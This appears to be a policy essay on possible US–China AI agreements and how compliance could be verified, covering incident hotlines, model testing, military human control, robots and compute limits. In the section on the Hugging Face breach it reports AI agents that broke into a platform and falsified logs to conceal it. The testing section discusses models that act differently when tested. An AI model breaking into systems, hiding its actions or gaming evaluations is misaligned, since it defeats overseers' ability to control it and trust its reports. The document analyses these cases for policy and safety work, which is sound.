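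| Geneva talks, May 2024 | One-day dialogue | Separate accounts only | None | No second round |
| UN resolutions on civilian AI, March and July 2024 | Non-binding resolutions | Yes | None | Both countries supported both texts |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Political commitment | Yes, in each government's account | None | No known breach and no known follow-up |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Political commitment to talk | Yes, in each government's account | None beyond seeing whether meetings happen | One round in September; the November round is unconfirmed |
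| Incident channel, September 2026 | Political commitment to create a line | Yes, in each government's account, without details | None announced | Not known to be open |
| Military crisis memorandum, promised September 2026 | Planned memorandum | Promised in the Chinese statement, text unpublished | Not known | Unsigned |
| Human involvement in major military action, November 2026 | Oral understanding, as Bessent describes it | No | None | China speaks only of human control in general |

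## What an agreement could restrict and how each side could check it

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a communication line for incidents, which commits them to very little. If they wanted to limit the technology itself, each would want to check the other's compliance. That would mean inspecting the other's data centres, weapons or robots, and what inspectors learned could also help in attacking those sites and systems.

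### The inspection dilemma

Arms races leave both sides poorer, yet governments seldom agree to limit weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is mainly because inspectors checking for compliance would also learn other things a government wants to keep secret, so governments often refuse to let them in. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because an honest government could always prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

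In their model, one state can arm secretly and the other monitors it. If future losses count as much as present ones, the first state will keep a deal when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects one that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the benefit of the deal, which a state loses if it is caught cheating. G is the gain from a successful programme, and k is the programme's cost.

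Suppose λ is 20%, G is 30, k is 1 and S is 10. The temptation to cheat is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. If spies and satellites would detect a programme 20% of the time, the expected loss is 0.36 × 10 = 3.6, so cheating is worthwhile. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 50%, the expected loss is 6 and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

But inspectors may also discover where a base is weak, which makes an attack more tempting for the state that sent them. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection would expose cheating without exposing too much else. Coe and Vaynman find that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it thought the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit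 large warships, which spies could count without permission.

Inspections of a data centre could expose its owner's most valuable secrets, the weights and training methods of its models. An inspector might also identify the power supply that a saboteur would need to cut. The data centre's location is less sensitive. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

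AI and robotics are also hard to restrict because they have civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that governments want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology. A ban on chips or robot arms would cost the economy a great deal, unlike a ban on poison gas. An agreement on AI therefore has to restrict particular uses, which are harder to observe than the equipment.

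### Reporting incidents

The easiest agreement would require each government to tell the other about serious AI incidents, without restricting anything else. The two governments have accepted the idea but haven't defined what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will handle communication on each side.

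A government could cheat by not reporting an incident, but the victims of an intrusion can hire investigators, and news of large accidents tends to get out. Presenting a deliberate attack as an accident would be worse. A notice can't rule that out, but it commits the sender to a specific account that the victim can compare with its own records.

Opposition is mild. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing" (China Daily, 2026, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*), in which the governments would discuss a few incidents, some already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. This would be quick to set up, but it would let each government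 leave out the incidents that embarrass it most.

### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also falsified logs to conceal what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The incident channel did not exist yet, so the breach is a good test case for the definitions people have since suggested. Some of the definitions in the table come from experts who spoke to VOA, and others come from Stan's account of the original American proposal and the one in Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

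| Possible reason for a notice | Source | Would the breach count? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets into websites in either country without permission | Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, in VOA | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown | Kyle Chan, in VOA | Probably not |
| A threat to national security | Stan | Arguable |
| Rogue AI operating anywhere in the world | Tom's Hardware | Yes |
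| An act that the other country could mistake for an attack | Tom's Hardware | Only if the agents had reached Chinese computers |

A definition based on harm would mean fewer notices. But while the agents were active, nobody could know how much harm they would do or which country's computers they would enter next. That is a good reason to include unauthorised access by agents even when the damage seems small, and to keep the first notice short.

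Only OpenAI could establish that the agents were its own, so Washington would have depended on the company to report this. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California has had such a rule since January 2026, but it normally gives companies 15 days, and they report to the state, which doesn't operate the line to Beijing. Chinese cybersecurity regulations give network operators only one to four hours to report serious incidents to the authorities. But those regulations were written for the operator whose network suffered the incident, and in this case the company whose software caused it had the important information.

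*How soon?* OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and the press coverage give these dates:

- 11–13 July: the agents attack Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the breach.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible.

If the duty to notify had begun when OpenAI identified its agents, Beijing would have heard nine days after the attack started. That delay would hardly matter for a break-in at an American company, but it would have been far too long if the target had been a Chinese power grid. The country under attack should therefore also be able to use the channel to ask the other government whether the attack came from its country. It should get an answer within hours, even if the other government can say only that it didn't order the attack and is questioning its companies.

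China would need to know when the intrusion began, whether it was continuing, how to recognise the agents' traffic and whom to call. Washington could withhold the model's weights, the design of the test and a description of the security flaws the agents exploited, which would help Chinese hackers. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense times will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. In this case there was less to protect, because OpenAI published its own report about six weeks after the attack.

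Early notices will often be wrong. The agents had tampered with logs, and outside investigators did not report on the agents' apparent motives until late August. If one government treated every correction as proof of bad faith, the other would soon stop sending notices.

### Testing models

The governments could also exchange testing methods, which Bessent has said he expects. In China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposes discussing how to measure the risk that people lose control of a model and how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Laboratories in both countries have these problems, and a solution would help one country without weakening the other.

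Exchanging testing methods restricts neither side, so a government could cheat only by holding back its best ones. Both governments would have good reasons to hold some back. For example, a thorough test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon includes a list of the knowledge a weapon maker lacks. Sharing how to build and score such a test is much safer than sharing its questions.

A stricter agreement would require each government to make its companies test new frontier models for agreed dangers before release, and to block the release of any model that failed. Abiri argues that this is the natural next subject for the dialogue, because incident notices help only after something has gone wrong.

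A company could break such a rule by releasing a model untested, or by testing a weaker version than the one it sells. The other government can check some of this without an inspection by downloading an open model, or buying access to a closed one, and running its own tests. An American government institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025 without Beijing's help.

Baker and colleagues describe the limits of such checks. A dishonest company might recognise testers by their questions or internet address and have the model behave well for them. Outsiders also cannot see models that a company or an army uses only internally, and these matter a great deal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal exercise, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them.

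Testing an unreleased model raises the inspection dilemma, because the foreign tester might steal the model. Confidential computing could help. Both parties send encrypted data to a chip that runs only a program they have both approved and outputs only the result. This hides the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the tester. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But the method depends on the chip's security, and each government might suspect the other of having tampered with the chip.

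The main obstacle to a joint testing rule is political. Trump opposes international regulation of AI, and Bessent spoke of exchanging "best practices", which companies would be free to ignore. Two similar national rules would be easier to achieve than one joint rule, and each government could still examine the other's public models.

### Military decisions

Trump and Xi have apparently agreed on human involvement in major military action. To become a rule, that understanding would need a list of the decisions it covers. Experts cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* propose red lines around nuclear systems and human control over cyberattacks with serious consequences. The list might begin with launching nuclear weapons, attacking the other side's nuclear command networks, and disabling power grids or hospitals.

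An army would probably cheat by letting its officers approve whatever the software recommended, and seldom by openly handing such a decision to a machine. From outside, that approval would look the same as real control. Satellites can't show how long an officer thought about an order, and neither army would let a foreign inspector sit in its command post.

Sealed records could help a little. Each army would log who approved an attack, when, and on what information. Every day it would send the other army a short digital fingerprint of the log, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered the log. After an incident, an army could disclose the relevant entry and show that it had not rewritten it. The fingerprint can't prove that the original entry was true. Neither government is known to have proposed such a system.

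Rules about visible behaviour would be easier to check. In a 1972 agreement, the American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships or interfere with their formations. Each side's crews could see whether the other was complying. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree on how close an armed drone may fly to the other's ships. Radar would detect a violation whether a person or software was flying the drone. Such a rule would not address most of the concerns critics have about autonomous weapons, but it would cover the encounters most likely to start a fight between the two countries.

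Rules about the software inside a weapon are much harder to check than the old limits on missiles. Inspectors could count intermediate-range missiles and watch workers destroy them. Small attack drones are harder to count, because each one fits in a backpack and the Pentagon wants hundreds of thousands. Opening a random sample would help little, because the same hardware can run software that waits for approval or software that doesn't. An army could install the permitted version before an inspection and the forbidden one afterward. Inspecting the software closely enough to prevent this would reveal how the drone recognises targets and resists jamming, which an enemy could use against it.

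### Robots in homes and factories

An agreement on civilian robots could set standards for physical safety and remote access. A manufacturer might have to list every server its robots contact, let the owner cut those connections, and keep a record of each remote session. As far as the public record shows, the two governments have not discussed this in their dialogue, and Washington currently prefers to exclude new foreign models. Zhang's proposal for robot safety rules and the work on international standards come closest to a starting point.

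Robots are easier to inspect than weapons because the buyer has the machine. An American laboratory can take a Chinese robot apart without entering China or seeing any other Chinese secret. Independent researchers have already found serious flaws in Unitree's robots this way. Anyone who monitors a robot's network traffic could also discover a connection that the manufacturer has hidden.

Software updates are again the weakness, because they can change a robot after it has passed every test. Buyers could require updates to go through their own servers, and install them only after a laboratory has tested them on a few robots. Hospitals and power companies could manage that, but a household with one robot couldn't. Testing would also delay fixes for security flaws, so the laboratories would have to work quickly.

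Physical limits are more reliable than software ones. A robot whose motors are too weak to crush a hand stays that way after an update, and a switch that cuts the power to the antenna works whatever the software does. Weak motors suit a robot that greets visitors, but a factory robot that has to lift 30 kilograms can't use them.

No government could track so many robots the way it might track large data centres. An agreement would have to rely on testing products and punishing companies that sell unsafe ones.

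### Limits on training and self-improvement

The most ambitious agreements would restrict the development of frontier models. They could cap the computing power used in a single training run, or require a pause before a company uses a new model to build its successor, as Amodei proposes for American companies. Researchers from both countries have asked for a ban on AI that improves itself without human approval. Trump has rejected controls on AI development, and Gao Wen in China would accept only narrow ones. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings meeting that arms control is not a suitable framework at this stage. He said governments see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate.

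A country could evade a cap by training in a hidden data centre, spreading the work over several sites, or telling inspectors that the chips were answering customers' questions. It could also stay under the cap and still get a dangerous model, because better methods achieve more with the same computing. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any fixed limit can last indefinitely. They see checks on large-scale computing as a way to find out what the newest models can do and prepare defences before those abilities become cheap and widespread.

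A pause before self-improvement is harder to check than a cap, because engineers could secretly use the new model to design experiments during the waiting period, on a small fraction of the company's chips. But to benefit much from this, the company would probably have to involve many employees, and any of them could report it. If 20 trusted people were enough, the rule would be almost impossible to enforce.

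### How to check large-scale computing

Although these limits are the hardest to agree on, they are easier to check than limits on drones. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, which is hard to hide. Baker and colleagues divide the task into two parts. A government declares its large data centres and what they are doing, and the other side verifies that the declaration is true and complete. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest point, so perfect records from known data centres are of little use if it can build a secret one.

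**Registers.** A chip register would list every advanced chip, its owner and its location. Inspectors would track a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. A register works best for new chips, because only a few factories can make them. It would start with a large gap, since nobody knows where all the chips already sold or smuggled have gone. China would also have to open the factories that make Huawei's processors to inspectors, and these are among the places it most wants to keep hidden from the United States.

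Signal delay can be used to estimate the maximum distance to a chip. A computer at a known location can send the chip a request and time the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so in a 10-millisecond round trip it covers at most 2,000 kilometres, which puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

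If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres, so it could be in southern Malaysia but not in China. The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light. To get around this, the owner would have to extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies and put a copy in a computer near Singapore.

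Inspectors can't tell from a chip's distance what it is computing, and they can't always tell which side of a border it is on. Hong Kong borders Shenzhen, so a short delay would not show which side the stored H200s were on. The method also arouses suspicion. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a back door. Nvidia said it didn't. Beijing might react differently to a check that also applied to American data centres, but nobody has tried one.

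**Power and site monitoring.** A hundred thousand Nvidia H100-generation chips need about 140 megawatts, including cooling. Satellites can spot the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines of a site that size. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other checks, because the images don't show what happens inside and a country could disguise a data centre as another kind of plant.

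Power meters inside a known data centre provide more information. They can show, for example, that a site is drawing full power when its owner has declared half the chips idle. But small violations could fall within the meters' margin of error. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 1% error corresponds to 1,000 chips, enough to train a model like DeepSeek V3 in about four months. That model is far behind today's frontier, so power checks are useful mainly for enforcing limits on the largest training runs.

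**Records of the work.** To check what the chips did, a verifier could repeat part of it:

1. While training a model, the company saves copies at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used in between.
2. The verifier picks some of these intervals at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training for each chosen interval and checks that it arrives at approximately the same model.
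4. The verifier adds up all the declared work and compares it with the chips' power use, to see whether any computing is missing.

If 5% of the intervals were false, repeating 60 of them would expose at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A company might still be able to fabricate records that pass this check, so researchers are looking for further tests to detect forgeries.

The trusted computer is meant to avoid the inspection dilemma. The inspecting side would supply and guard the chips. The inspected side would control the room around them and let very little information out, such as "pass" or "fail". The inspected side could then load its model into the computer without letting the inspectors take a copy.

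Baker and colleagues group the possible verification methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the whole system would not fail if one layer did. The table summarizes their assessment of how ready the methods are.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use, but neutral parties can't easily check the findings |
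| Whistleblowers | Employees can report violations safely | Could begin soon, though success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | Could begin soon, but people can lie |
| Sensors | Devices measure the chips' power use and other physical signs | Needs research, new equipment and trusted computers |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data that chips exchange | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
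| Security features in the chips | Each chip signs records of its own work | Faces severe security problems and may require new chips |

The last of these would reveal most about what a chip did, but it relies on hardware whose security people have repeatedly broken. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified security component from Intel. If existing chips proved too insecure, their owners might have to replace them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and many more are in use now.

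Their working paper had not been peer reviewed, and it describes possible systems rather than tested ones. According to the paper, a determined government could probably get around both the devices and the chip features until engineers make substantial progress. So if Trump and Xi agreed on a training limit next month, they would have to rely on intelligence, satellites, meters and employees.

Whistleblowing might not work well in China, where an engineer who tells foreigners about a secret state project may face a long prison sentence. American engineers who gave secrets to Beijing would also risk punishment, unless the agreement protected them. An agreement that relied on whistleblowers would therefore favour the country that punished them more harshly.

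The verification equipment is worth developing before there is an agreement, because the work takes years and a government that wanted a deal after a disaster could not wait that long. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a small trusted computer and a harmless model, and invite each other to break the system. A failure would do little harm, and both governments would learn what not to rely on.

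### Would anyone answer the line?

An incident channel needs much less equipment, but it works only if governments use it. The Cold War record is encouraging. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship. Without an explanation, the Soviets might have mistaken the flights for an intervention in the Arab-Israeli war. An AI incident channel would similarly let each government explain actions that the other might misread.

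In 1987, Washington and Moscow also created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses them as a model for AI, though one with limitations that the new channel should avoid. The centers' staff mostly handle routine messages, such as advance notices of missile tests. This routine is valuable because the people at both ends know the forms, the equipment works, and a message doesn't by itself signal a crisis. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would still give notice of missile launches under an older agreement.

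The US and China have a worse record of communicating in crises. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on Hainan, and American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said that when Washington had used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

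In one important success, the top American general, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 after learning from intelligence reports that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. Milley assured him that none was planned, and called again in January 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol. Li took both calls, and it probably helped that the two had spoken before.

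Crisis lines have failed for political as well as technical reasons. Chinese officers often can't speak for their government until the leadership has decided on a position, and that takes time. Beijing also cuts off military contacts to show displeasure, as it did over Taiwan in 2022. Some Chinese strategists oppose crisis lines in principle, arguing that making close encounters safer encourages the United States to keep sending ships and aircraft near China's coast.

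That objection is weaker for AI, since neither country benefits from agents that nobody controls. But the balloon incident is a worrying precedent. China refused to talk when its own equipment caused the trouble, and a government whose company has lost control of an AI agent may be just as embarrassed. The US government might also hesitate to notify Beijing if it feared that doing so would reveal a weakness or lead to a scandal at home.

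The best remedy is to use the channel routinely. Triolo expects it to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions. They could exchange test messages every week and report minor incidents as they occur, without asking a minister each time. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that both leaders should learn quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems, so the staff would also need a way to contact them at any hour.

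Judging by its record, China would probably answer a routine question about a stray agent in a quiet month. It is much less certain to answer during a confrontation over Taiwan, when a mistaken accusation would be most dangerous. The governments could reduce the risk by promising to keep the AI line open when they suspend other contacts. With a weekly test message, each would at least learn promptly if the other had broken that promise.
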